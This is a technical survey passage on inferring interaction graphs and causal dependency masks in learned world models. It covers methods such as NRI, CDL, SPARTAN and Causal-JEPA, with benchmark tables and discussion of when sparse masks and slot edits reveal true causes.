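A magnet moving out of sight under a table can drag two steel balls along with it. The balls barely affect each other, but the position of one shows roughly where the magnet is, which helps to predict the other. A model that receives only the balls' trajectories can therefore predict them better by linking the balls. Someone could expose this false link by picking up one ball and checking whether the other still moves the same way, but recorded motion alone may not reveal the error.

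Granger causality, a much older test for time series, has the same weakness. It treats A as a cause of B if A's past improves the prediction of B beyond what B's own past allows. Applied to the table, it would find that one ball causes the other to move. Amortised causal discovery combines this idea with NRI's approach to training. Older methods fit a new model to each recording. Amortised causal discovery instead trains one encoder on many recordings that have different links but follow the same laws, and the encoder can then infer the links in a new recording without being refitted. Sharing the laws across recordings makes better use of the data, but it does not help detect a hidden cause such as the magnet.

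Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, measured how much hidden objects matter. They kept five objects visible, added between one and five hidden ones, and trained NRI on the visible trajectories. They compared it with their own method, SIHA, which estimates the hidden trajectories, runs NRI on the completed set, and uses the inferred links to improve the estimates. The table shows the accuracy for links between visible objects, in %:

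| Hidden objects | Springs: NRI / SIHA | Charges: NRI / SIHA | Oscillators: NRI / SIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 / 99.7 | 71.4 / 79.5 | 85.0 / 91.8 |
| 3 | 72.9 / 97.2 | 62.1 / 72.3 | 65.2 / 84.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 / 93.1 | 59.0 / 66.6 | 58.3 / 68.5 |

NRI scored 99.9% on five particles with springs when everything was visible, so even that system becomes unreliable when a few objects are out of view. These accuracies count false links and missed links together, and don't show how many errors are of the magnet kind.

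SIHA's advantage depends on training with complete recordings, in which the objects that will later be hidden are still visible. When Gong and colleagues removed this supervision, the results were much worse. Even with it, links between two hidden objects remained hard to infer, at 57% for springs with five hidden objects. A robot could sometimes get such recordings, for example if it trains in a laboratory with many cameras and later works with one. This training wouldn't help with an object that no camera recorded.

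### Links that come and go

NRI infers one graph for a whole recording. This works for springs, which are always attached, but not for collisions. Any two balls bouncing in a box can hit each other, so the only correct fixed graph links every pair, which doesn't show which balls collided or when.

Kipf and colleagues found that the graph for the walking person depended on the phase of the step. Recomputing it at every time step during testing improved predictions, but training still assumed a fixed graph. Dynamic NRI (dNRI), which Graber and Schwing introduced in 2020, also lets the graph change during training. Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves (2021) explain in *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* that a prior network predicts the links at each step from the past states and past links. During training, an encoder that also receives the future states proposes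 links, and the objective pulls the prior's and encoder's predictions towards each other.

In a rollout the future is unknown, so the links have to come from the prior network. Someone inspecting a planner would see these links, which may be less accurate than the ones the encoder infers afterwards from the full recording.

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, dNRI reduced the prediction error on walking from 0.85 to 0.25 and on basketball from 0.31 to 0.16. Their own model had even lower errors, 0.13 and 0.08, although its links stay fixed over time. It describes each link with a vector of continuous numbers instead of a type. This flexibility helps with complicated motion, but readers have to interpret many points instead of a short list of types. In simulations with two to four types of link, grouping the points recovered the right number of types every time.

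### Several forces, symmetry and parts

Two objects can also interact in more than one way at once. If three forces may each be present or absent, NRI needs 2^3 = 8 edge types to cover the combinations, and it treats a pair with two forces right and one wrong as entirely wrong. Webb and colleagues' factorised NRI instead uses three separate graphs with two edge types each. With two forces, the share of pairs with every force correct rose from 89% to 94%. With three, it rose from 58% to 63%, but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Separate graphs are also easier to read, since each one should describe a single force.

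Knowing something about the links in advance reduces the number of possible graphs. A spring acts on both particles it connects, so five particles have only 10 independent links and 1,024 possible graphs, instead of about a million if the two directions could differ. With charges, if particle 1 attracts both 2 and 3, then 2 and 3 must repel each other, so five particles allow only 16 patterns. NRI's encoder cannot enforce this constraint on charges because it chooses each link independently.

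Chen, Wang and Li (2021), in *Neural Relational Inference with Efficient Message Passing Mechanisms*, let the links exchange information before the model chooses their types. They also added a penalty when the probabilities for the link from i to j differ from those for the link from j to i. With ten charged particles, accuracy was 79.3% without the penalty, 81.6% with it, and 80.4% when they forced the two directions to be identical. They suggest that forcing the directions to match limits what the model can explore during training.

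They compared their method, NRI-MPM, with two others. SUGAR forces links to be symmetric. ModularMeta, which Alet and colleagues first published in 2019 and describe in *Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (2023), searches over the whole graph for each new system instead of predicting the links in one pass. These are the accuracies for ten objects, in %:

| Method | Springs | Charges | Oscillators |
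|---|---|---|---|
| NRI | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| SUGAR | 98.3 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| ModularMeta | 98.8 | 63.8 | 89.6 |
| NRI-MPM | 99.1 | 81.6 | 80.3 |

No method is best on all three systems, so someone with an unfamiliar system can't know which to trust. ModularMeta was also much slower, and its predictions for the oscillators were the worst of the four even though its links were the most accurate.

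Kofinas and colleagues instead build in the fact that turning the camera changes the objects' coordinates but not their interactions. Their model describes each object's neighbours relative to that object's position and heading, using the direction of its velocity when the heading is unknown. When the headings are known, the inferred links are the same from every viewpoint. A model that works in the camera's coordinates would have to learn this consistency from data.

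Stanić and colleagues' hierarchical relational inference (HRI) starts from images and models objects as made of parts. It divides the image features by location, combines neighbouring locations into larger units, and infers links within a three-level hierarchy. Messages travel from parts to wholes, then between parts of the same whole, then from wholes to parts. In one test, springs connected visible balls through balls that never appeared in the image. HRI predicted these videos better than an image-based version of NRI, and in published examples the graph it inferred looked more like the true one.

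They could not run a comparison with the true graph as input, because they did not know which learned unit corresponded to which ball. Checking any link between slots requires knowing which object each slot represents. Each HRI unit is also tied to a region of the image, so when a ball rolls across the picture, it moves from one unit to another and its links move too.

### Larger and noisier systems

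Accuracy is a poor measure in large systems with few links. If 200 of the 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 objects are linked, a model that always predicts "no link" is 98% accurate. Researchers therefore use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a model ranks linked pairs above unlinked ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of pairs that are linked, here 0.02.

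*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) compares several methods on four simulated systems with 10 and 100 objects. AIDD, the strongest discrete-time method, was almost perfect on springs but weaker on oscillators at both sizes. On 100 model neurons, its AUPRC fell to 0.18 on one kind of random graph and 0.01 on another. SCOTCH, a continuous-time method, scored between 0.02 and 0.37 with 100 objects. The paper's own method, NOGI, performed better. Every recording in this benchmark comes from the same graph, so a method can combine evidence from all of them, whereas NRI has to infer a new graph from each short recording.

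Noise is a separate problem, with less evidence about it. *Machine learning the interaction network in coupled dynamical systems* (2023) found that NRI inferred links well in two deterministic systems and left random systems for future work. Measurement error alone could hide a weak link. In the earlier example, the spring changed the ball's speed by 0.01 per step. If a camera misplaces the ball by about 0.01 in each frame, a speed calculated from two frames is off by about 0.014, which is more than the spring's effect over one step.

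## Do learned dependency masks show what causes what?

NRI infers links from recorded motion, without an agent that acts. Other researchers give an agent's world model a learned dependency mask, a table of zeros and ones that controls which variables and actions the model may use to predict each variable. If the ones mark real causes, a person could read from the mask what affects what. Whether they do depends heavily on the data and on how the method chooses where to put the ones.

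### The factored Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes an agent's world by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything that matters for predicting the next state. In the factored version, the state is a list of variables, s = (s_1, …, s_N), and the probability of the next state s′ splits into one factor per variable:

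p(s′ | s, a) = Π_j p(s′_j | Pa(j))

Pa(j), the parents of variable j, are the current variables and actions that its next value depends on. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, use the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. The correct mask has a row for each input and a column for each prediction:

| Input | Next state of door A | Next state of door B | Next clock time |
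|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Door B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot's action | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A dense model may use all 12 entries. If door A was usually open in the afternoon during training, the model might predict the door from the clock and then fail at a time of day it had not seen.

### Testing one edge at a time

The method of Wang and colleagues, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), predicts each variable twice, once from all the inputs and once with one candidate cause hidden. The average gap between the two predictions estimates the conditional mutual information (CMI), which is how much the candidate adds to what the other inputs already reveal:

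CMI(i → j) = average of log [ p(s′_j | s, a) / p(s′_j | s without s_i, a) ]

A gap of 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the true outcome is typically about 2.7 times as probable when the model is given the candidate. If a model gives the true next state of door A a probability of 0.9 with the robot's action and 0.5 without it, the gap is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. If hiding the clock leaves the probability at 0.9, the gap is zero. CDL keeps edges whose gap reaches a chosen threshold and masks out the rest.

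Training a separate model for every pair of variables would be too slow, so CDL uses one network for each predicted variable. The network turns each input into a vector of features and takes the largest value at each position across the inputs. To hide an input, CDL sets its features to minus infinity, so they can never be the largest. CDL hides a randomly chosen input at each training update, so the network learns to predict with any one input missing.

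Wang and colleagues prove that this single test per edge is enough to identify causes, provided that the following assumptions hold:

- The model observes every state variable, and the dynamics are Markov.
- The statistics reflect the causal graph. In particular, under the assumption called faithfulness, every real influence shows up as a dependence in the data, so two influences never cancel out exactly.
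- No variable affects another within the same time step or backwards in time.
- Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of each other.
- Every variable affects its own next value.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on how long a step lasts. If a hand pushes a ball into a cup within one step, the mask will show the hand acting directly on the cup. Wang and colleagues note that the assumption also rules out redundant variables, such as including both a robot arm's joint angles and its gripper position. They add that the independence assumption may not hold for images.

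CDL was tested in two simulated settings. In the chemical environment, an action recolours one of ten objects, and the change spreads to others along a hidden graph. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm shares a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moves at random and three moving markers that affect nothing. The table gives the percentage of possible edges that each method classified correctly. The comparison method learns the mask directly, with a penalty for each edge.

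| Environment | CDL | Mask with a sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider graph | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Chemical, chain graph | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Chemical, full graph | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Manipulation | 90.2 | 84.4 |

The manipulation environment has 23 state variables and 552 possible edges, so 90.2% accuracy means about 54 errors. Many of these variables are single coordinates of the same object. When Wang and colleagues grouped the edges by object, the learned graph matched the true one, so the graph is easier to trust for dependencies between objects than for those between individual variables.

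On familiar states, CDL and the dense models predicted about equally well. When Wang and colleagues moved the markers, or the objects in the chemical environment, to unfamiliar positions, CDL still predicted well and the dense models did much worse. This is good evidence that CDL had removed harmful dependencies, even if some edges were wrong.

The graph also shows which variables a planner can ignore. CDL keeps the variables that the robot can change and those that influence them, such as an obstacle in front of a door. It drops the rest, such as the clock. With the smaller state, the robot needed less experience to learn to lift and stack cubes. This fails if the task depends on a dropped variable, for example if the robot earns a reward for opening a door at 1 pm.

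### Why one mask for all situations misleads

CDL scores a variable by how much it improves prediction, averaged over all the data, so a cause that rarely acts can look unimportant. Suppose a hand touches a ball in 2% of the recorded steps. Knowing the hand's position improves the prediction of the ball by 1 nat in those steps and by nothing in the others. The average is 0.02 nats, so a threshold of 0.05 nats removes a real cause.

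These numbers are realistic. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.02, which would barely keep this edge and would delete it if the hand touched the ball in 1% of steps. A lower threshold would let some false edges through, because the estimated gaps contain errors. The average also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the robot touched the ball in 20% of steps, the measured gap would be 0.2 nats in the same world.

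A sparsity penalty has the same problem. Wang and colleagues observe that a large penalty worsens the prediction of rare events, while a small one does not remove spurious correlations between frequent events. They present the lack of a penalty to tune as an advantage of their own test, but its threshold forces a similar compromise.

Even a perfect global mask may contain little information, as with the bouncing balls, where the only correct fixed graph links every pair. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked how often edges are missing from the global graph in eight standard simulated control tasks, such as running and spinning an object with a finger. They used the simulator to calculate the derivative of each state variable at the next step with respect to each current state variable and action. If a derivative is always zero, the edge is missing.

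Four of the eight tasks had no such zeros, and in the others they made up between 5% and 19% of the entries for state variables. Every action affected every variable at some point. Temporary zeros were much more common. In the task where a finger turns an object, zeros were more common when the finger was not touching it. These results undermine the idea that sparse global masks suit robotics in general. But most of these tasks involve a single jointed body, in which moving one part affects the others, so a scene with separate objects on a table could be much sparser. Pandaram and colleagues also counted any derivative above a trillionth as an influence, which includes effects too small to matter.

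### A short list of graphs

A local causal graph contains only the dependencies that are active in the current situation. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a home robot. While a door is closed, only objects in the robot's room matter for its predictions, but when the door is open, objects in the other room matter too.

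Their method sorts situations into groups and learns one mask for each group. An encoder turns the current state and action into a vector, and the method replaces that vector with the nearest of 16 learned codes. A decoder turns the code into a mask, and the dynamics model predicts the next state using only the inputs the mask allows. The loss penalizes prediction errors and adds a small penalty for each edge in the mask. Two more terms keep the codes close to the vectors they replace.

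In the ball example, a separate mask for moments of contact lets the model keep the edge from the hand to the ball. With one global mask, the edge improves prediction by only 0.02 nats on average, so a penalty of 0.05 would remove it. With the separate mask, the edge improves prediction by 1 nat during contact, and the penalty applies only then. The average gain is still 0.02 nats, but the average penalty falls to 0.001.

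Hwang and colleagues prove that, with enough codes and a small enough penalty, the best-scoring solution groups the situations correctly and finds the true graph for each. The proof assumes that the model observes all the state variables, that no hidden variable affects two of them, and that every statistical independence among the variables follows from the causal graph. Training may not find the best-scoring solution.

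One test used a modified chemical environment. When the first object is red, every other object's colour depends only on that object. Otherwise, each object depends on all the earlier ones. At test time, the first object was always red, and the observed colours of some other objects were corrupted. A model that had learned the rule should ignore those objects because they were irrelevant. The table gives the accuracy, in %, for predicting the remaining objects. Guessing would score about 20%.

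| Model | No corruption | 2 corrupted | 4 corrupted | 6 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 88 | 31 | 30 | 32 |
| CDL | 89 | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| True global graph | 90 | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 89 | 66 | 58 | 49 |

The model with the true global graph did no better than CDL. Its mask was correct for the environment as a whole but still let corrupted objects affect its predictions in situations where they were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues' model did much better, although its lead shrank as more objects were corrupted and its results varied considerably between runs.

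With only four codes, every training example with a red first object received the same code, and the mask for that code matched the true graph. Most of the corrupted test examples received it too. A person could therefore inspect four masks instead of a new one at every step, though they would still have to work out what the situations that share a code have in common.

### SPARTAN's sparse attention

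*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) computes a new mask at every step inside a transformer whose inputs are vectors for separate objects. Ordinary attention weights are a poor substitute for a mask because a network can pass all the information it needs through a small weight, and can give large weights to irrelevant objects without losing accuracy. Keeping only the large weights may therefore remove a real cause and leave a false one.

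SPARTAN uses hard attention, in which a link is either open or closed. For objects i and j, it calculates the probability of an open link from the query of i and the key of j:

A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i · k_j))

The function σ turns the match into a probability. If A_ij is 0, no information passes directly from j to i in that layer. Information can still take a detour through another object when there are several layers. Suppose the ball receives information from the hand in the first layer and the cup receives information from the ball in the second. Neither layer links the hand to the cup, but the prediction for the cup depends on the hand. To include such routes, Lei and colleagues multiply the masks of all L layers:

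Ā = (A^L + I) … (A^2 + I)(A^1 + I)

The identity matrix I is included because each object also keeps its own information from layer to layer. Each entry of Ā counts the routes from one object to another, and an entry of zero means the first object does not influence the second.

Training reduces the expected number of routes, but only while the prediction loss stays at or below that of a fully connected model. Lei and colleagues chose this constraint because a fixed penalty could remove every link. They measured graph errors with the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that differ from the reference graph:

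| Setting | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with altered dynamics | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE (balls, ladders and cannons) | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Recorded traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

The comparison gave the ordinary transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues picked its attention threshold using the true graphs. The traffic numbers are weaker evidence, since the reference graphs are people's judgements about which vehicles mattered, but the differences are large in the two simulated settings. Prediction error was similar (8.60 for SPARTAN and 8.83 for the transformer in Pong), so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the transformer's false edges.

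Lei and colleagues tested the learned graphs by removing objects that did not affect the prediction and measuring how much the error changed. SPARTAN's error changed much less than the ordinary transformer's. The error of the model with a fixed graph also changed little in Pong, where the true graph barely changes, but it changed more in CREATE, where the true graph depends on the state. In traffic scenes, an earlier method that trained on modified scenes had reduced the change in error to 22%, and SPARTAN's change was even smaller.

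Lei and colleagues also tested how quickly SPARTAN adapts when the dynamics change. In the simulated settings, it trains on several versions of an environment, for example with different gravity. It receives a label for each version, but not which objects the change affects. It learns a vector for each version and opens links from that vector only to the affected objects. For a new version, it keeps the rest of the network fixed and searches for a vector that fits five recorded trajectories. In familiar versions, this often reduced the error to the level SPARTAN reached when given the version's label. SPARTAN also adapted best to new combinations of changes in Pong and to different numbers of objects in CREATE. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail on completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, and that they have no proof that it recovers the true local graphs.

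### From pixels to interactions

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces FIOC-WM, which learns the objects and the graph from pixels. It starts from the features of a pretrained vision network, DINOv2 or R3M, and groups them with Slot Attention. Like Dyn-O, it then splits each slot into a constant part, c, and a changing part, d. Leaving out random noise, the next changing part of object i is

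d′_i = f_self(d_i, c_i, a) + Σ_j f_inter(d_i, d_j, c_j)

where the sum covers only the objects that the current graph links to i. The graph comes from either a learned mask or tests like those of CDL. An absent link removes a term from the sum, so the graph directly limits what the prediction can use.

FIOC-WM also uses the graph to choose actions. A high-level policy selects the next interaction, and a low-level policy outputs actions meant to produce it. To move a kettle to the stove, the robot first creates a link between its arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. The plan can therefore be read as a list of intended contacts.

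The table gives success rates on tasks with unfamiliar combinations of object properties. EIT is an object-centric agent without a world model.

| Tasks | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | EIT | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing and switching | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| i-Gibson (household) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Libero (household and tabletop) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The paper claims that FIOC-WM beats the other methods in all generalisation tasks, but it scored lower than two of them in pushing and switching. Many of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. FIOC-WM's lead over EIT was somewhat larger on new combinations of skills, where it scored 0.81 against EIT's 0.73 in pushing and switching, and 0.73 against 0.65 in a simulated kitchen.

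On Libero, replacing the learned graph with one that linked every pair of objects cut the success rate from 0.81 to 0.63. The learned graph helped with control, but that does not show that its edges were correct. In Sprites-World, a simulation of simple 2D shapes where the true graph is known, the inferred graphs were more accurate than graphs read from attention weights. Kitchens are harder because one slot may hold parts of two objects, and a link between slots would then not correspond to a link between objects.

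The four methods begin from very different information, so their graph scores do not measure the same achievement:

| Method | What it takes as given | Form of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | True state variables | One for all situations |
| Hwang and colleagues | True state variables | One for each learned group of situations |
| SPARTAN | True object outlines in images, or recorded vehicle positions and maps | A new one at every step |
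| FIOC-WM | Pixels and a pretrained vision network | A new one at every step |

### Does sparsity reveal causes?

A variable is predictive if knowing its value improves the forecast, and it is a cause if changing its value would change the outcome. Predictive variables are often causes, which is why sparse masks can recover true causal graphs in simulations. But when variables are correlated in the data, one can be predictive without being a cause.

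Suppose a robot presses a button that turns on a lamp, and a buzzer sounds with every press. The button and the buzzer predict the lamp equally well. A sparsity penalty will keep one edge, which is the right number, but it may keep the buzzer's, because nothing in the loss favours the button. CDL's test would delete both edges, because it hides one variable at a time and the other still predicts the lamp. If the robot presses the button half the time, hiding both would raise the prediction loss by 0.69 nats, but CDL doesn't test this. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes faithfulness, which the robot's data violates.

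A variable that isn't the cause can predict better than the one that is. If the button's sensor is right 90% of the time and the buzzer matches the press 95% of the time, a model that may use only one of them should predict better from the buzzer. *Do-JEPA* describes a synthetic test with this kind of correlation, in which a sparse mask sent the action to an irrelevant slot in every test case.

Theorems about sparsity avoid this problem through their other conditions. For example, *CausalWAM* (2026) proves a result about which parts of the state cause an agent's actions. Its other conditions guarantee that a well-fitting model depends on all the true causes, though it may also depend on other inputs. The sparsity condition, which requires the model to use no more inputs than the true mechanism, only removes the extra ones.

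Hidden variables cause a different error, as with the magnet that drags two balls from under a table. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) analyses a hidden common cause in linear systems with Gaussian noise. It shows that as the dataset grows, a weaker correlation is enough to favour a false edge, so collecting more of the same data makes the mistake more likely.

A good prediction score is also weak evidence for a graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares 1,240 training runs of six kinds of world model on 295 datasets. Among comparable runs, those with larger errors in the graph tended to have larger prediction errors in the hardest unfamiliar conditions (correlation 0.59). But the correlation was 0.69 for one of the six models, which never received a graph, so the graph could not have caused the pattern there. A likely explanation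 is that some datasets make both the graph and the predictions harder to learn.

Interventions can show whether the button or the buzzer turns on the lamp. If the robot sounds the buzzer without pressing the button, the lamp stays off, and any model that relied on the buzzer will wrongly predict that it turns on. CDL tries to collect such data by rewarding the agent for reaching states where the dense model predicts better than the masked one, since the mask may be missing an edge there. In the manipulation environment, this gave a graph accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 89.1% for choosing skills at random and 88.9% for seeking out large prediction errors. The agent that sought out large errors kept returning to events that were unpredictable because they were random. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) also alternates between intervening and updating its graphs.

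CDL's gain from better exploration was small, perhaps because the simulator placed objects at random positions at the start of each episode, which breaks many accidental correlations. A robot in a real kitchen would not have its objects randomly rearranged this way.

Purely random actions rarely produce interesting contacts. When FIOC-WM learned its world model from random actions instead of the actions of trained policies, its success rate on Libero fell from 0.81 to 0.64. Trained policies produce more interactions, but they repeat habits, such as always moving the hand towards the ball, that create new correlations. A robot can break such a correlation by occasionally acting differently in the same situation, but it cannot do this for variables outside its control, such as the weather or another driver's intentions.

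## Does changing one slot change only one object?

A probe can show that a slot contains some information, but not that the transition model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can use a slot intervention. They change the slot's contents by hand, run the model, and check whether its predictions change as they should if the slot describes one particular object.

### What an edit should do

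Suppose block 1 is at position 3 and slides one cell to the right at each step, while block 2 stands still at position 7. Block 1 stops when the next cell is full, so after six steps it is at 6. If slot 2 means "block 2" and nothing else, edits to slot 2 should have these effects:

| Edit to slot 2 | Change straight after the edit | Block 1 after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 |
| Delete the slot | Block 2 disappears | 9 |
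| Swap in a slot from another scene, with a red block at 5 | A red block at 5 replaces block 2 | 4 |
| Change the position from 7 to 9 | Block 2 jumps to 9 | 8 |
| Change the colour | Block 2 has a new colour | 6 |

Block 1 should still be at 3 immediately after every edit. Only one object should change at first, but the change should then spread to any object that block 2 would have affected. If slot 2 were deleted and block 1 still stopped at 6, the edit would have failed even though it changed only one object.

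A model that stores the sum of two blocks' positions in slot 1 (10) and their difference in slot 2 (−4) fails this test. Setting slot 2 to zero leaves a sum of 10 and a difference of 0, which moves both blocks, from positions 3 and 7 to position 5.

The last column of the table follows from the rules of this tiny world. In general, an edit's effect should be compared with the effect of the same change in the real environment or its simulator, starting from the same state. Everything else must also stay the same, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the same-world constraint. If hidden background factors differ between two rollouts, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the change, even if both rollouts are plausible. For example, if a model samples its predictions at random, the edited and unedited rollouts should use the same random numbers.

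Comparing changes instead of final positions also makes sense. Suppose the model predicts block 1 at 5 without the edit and at 8 after deleting slot 2. Both positions are off by one cell in the same direction, so the predicted effect of the deletion, three cells, is exactly right. Conversely, a model that ignores the edit can be close to the true position if the edit has only a small effect.

### Why a clean picture is weak evidence

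Many demonstrations of slot edits show only a decoded image. In models that draw each slot separately, a clean image is almost guaranteed, because deleting slot 2 removes whatever it was drawing. But the transition model reads the whole slot, and Brady and colleagues' experiments suggest that a slot can contain information about other objects that the decoder ignores. If slot 1 contains a hidden copy of block 2's position, the image without block 2 looks correct, but block 1 may still stop at 6 in front of an empty cell.

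The edited state may also be unlike anything in the training data. A model trained only on scenes with two blocks has never had to predict from an empty slot. Swapping slots can put two solid blocks in the same cell, and a new position can contradict the speed the model inferred from earlier frames. Neural networks are often unreliable on such inputs, so a bad rollout does not prove that the slot represented something else.

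To help separate these explanations, researchers can make the change in the simulator, pass the resulting observation through the model's own encoder, and roll forward from there. If block 1 now moves correctly, the model can handle a world with one block, and the problem lies in the slot edit. If block 1 still stops at 6, the transition model predicts that world incorrectly.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran this check on a model with a single hidden state of 192 numbers instead of slots. The model predicts the motion of two colliding discs from noisy measurements of their positions and velocities. They trained it partly on trajectories with one disc's velocity altered, so the edited states resembled its training data. They used the differences between altered and unaltered runs to learn a four-dimensional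 correction to the hidden state, intended to produce a requested change in velocity.

The researchers applied the correction once, let the model run for 12 steps without new observations, and compared the result with the simulator. They also tried random corrections and corrections aimed at the wrong target, which should not produce the requested future. Velocity edits met their criteria, including that the result hold on at least two of three newly trained models. Position edits failed the tests of whether the change was specific to its target.

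Some precise edits therefore don't need slots. But Liu and Chen needed altered trajectories and the true physical state to build their correction, and the correction's effect quickly spread through the rest of the hidden state. A person could not have found "the velocity of disc 1" by looking at the 192 numbers.

### Edits to particles and relations

Deep latent particles are easier to edit because their positions have labelled entries. *DDLP* (2023) encoded videos of simple moving objects, shifted one particle to answer questions such as "what if the green ball moved to the left?", and decoded the rollout. Because the model assumes that objects move only a little between frames, the researchers made the same shift in each of the first four frames to avoid a sudden jump. They also edited objects' size and appearance. They concluded that the model generalises well to such edits, but they showed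 only example videos and did not measure the results against the true outcome. Dyn-O's swaps of objects' appearance have the same limitation.

Sood and Lee (2026), in *FORCE*, did compare the results of edits with a simulator, but they edited the relation between two slots, not the slots themselves. Their model takes the centre of each slot's attention map as the object's position and estimates the object's velocity from pixel movement. A network then uses 16 frames of motion to compute a vector for each pair of slots, and this vector stays fixed for the whole rollout. In C-SWM, by contrast, the GNN recomputes every message at each step, so an edit to a message would last only one step.

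Sood and Lee turn each pair's vector into two numbers, α and β, which set a spring-like force:

force = α × distance − β

The force is zero at the resting distance β/α, which is 2 when α = 0.5 and β = 1. Raising β to 1.5 increases this distance to 3, and setting both α and β to zero removes the link. Other edits copied the resting distance from one pair of objects to another and created links between unconnected objects.

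The score compares the direction in which an edit shifts each object by the end of the rollout with the direction of the shift in the simulator. It is the average cosine of the angle between the two shifts, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine counts as 0 if the model does not respond. For three of the four kinds of edit, ordinary rollout error was 4 to 11 times larger than the true effect of the edit, so comparing final positions would hardly have shown whether an edit had been made.

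Edits based on video scored between 0.19 and 0.37. When Sood and Lee trained and tested the same design on exact object positions, the scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.85. Even these scores may overstate how well the design works. The cosine ignores the size of a shift, so moving every object a tenth as far as it should go would still score 1. The model also uses the simulator's own rule for updating positions and velocities, so it has to learn only the forces.

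They then added noise to the exact positions. Once the error exceeded about 1.7 pixels in 224-pixel-wide frames, the learned dynamics predicted worse than assuming that no forces acted on the objects. The slots' positions were off by 3.8 pixels. The largest share of the shortfall came from the starting state, especially the velocity, which is hard to estimate from imprecise positions. FG-ARI and mBO don't measure this precision directly, so slots with good masks could still be too imprecise to edit.

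Comparisons like this are rare. Sood and Lee found only one earlier learned model, V-CDN, that edited an inferred link between two objects and scored the result against a simulator. Those edits needed a mapping to the simulator's parameters, which V-CDN's developers had fitted using the true values. None of the experiments above compares a rollout with one slot deleted to a simulation without that object, which would be the simplest comparison.

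Benchmarks for video generators already use this standard, but they change the input instead of the latent state. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) deletes, moves or resizes one object in a simulated scene, or changes its mass, and simulates each of the 2,832 variants separately. A change in mass leaves the first image the same, so a model that receives only that image cannot respond to it. *What-If World* (2026) uses 319 pairs of inputs that differ in one variable. The best of nine video models scored only 51.7% on the paired measure, and models that produced plausible individual videos did not always respond correctly to the change.

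### Hiding slots during training

In *Causal-JEPA* (February 2026), the intervention takes place during training. The model receives slots from a frozen encoder, and the researchers hide some of them throughout the recent past, leaving only each hidden object's first frame. A transformer has to fill in the missing slots and predict all the future ones. For object i at a hidden time τ, it receives

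z̃_τ^i = φ(z_{t₀}^i) + e_τ

where φ is a learned linear map of the slot at the first time t₀, and e_τ identifies the time step. Without the first frame, the transformer would not know which object to fill in, because slots have no fixed order. The loss adds the squared errors for the hidden past and the future.

Suppose two balls collide and the researchers hide ball 1. The transformer can use the sudden change in ball 2's motion to infer where ball 1 was. If ball 1 were visible, extending its path would usually give a good prediction, so training would put less pressure on the model to learn how the balls interact. The researchers hide objects only during training.

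**The CLEVRER questions.** CLEVRER's videos of colliding solids come with questions about what happened, why, what will happen next, and what would have happened without a certain object. The researchers rolled each video forward from 128 to 160 frames. They then trained a separate transformer, ALOE, to answer the questions from the slots. The table gives accuracy on counterfactual questions, in %, for two slot encoders with seven slots each:

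| Slots hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.68 | 41.10 |
| 1 | 49.67 | 43.13 |
| 2 | 50.25 | 60.19 |
| 3 | 63.60 | 43.77 |
| 4 | 68.81 | 34.06 |

With VideoSAUR, hiding four slots raised accuracy by 21 points. A question counts as correct only if the model judges every answer option correctly, which makes the gain look larger. Accuracy on single options rose from 79.53% to 88.67%, cutting errors by almost half. Accuracy also rose on the other kinds of question, for example from 75.04% to 86.93% on predictions. These results come from the validation set because the test set's scoring server was unavailable.

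With SAVi, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four was worse than hiding none. Someone with a new encoder would have to find the right number by trial. Hiding whole objects may not be essential. Hiding a similar share of slot vectors at random, without keeping to whole objects, gave a counterfactual accuracy of 68.88%.

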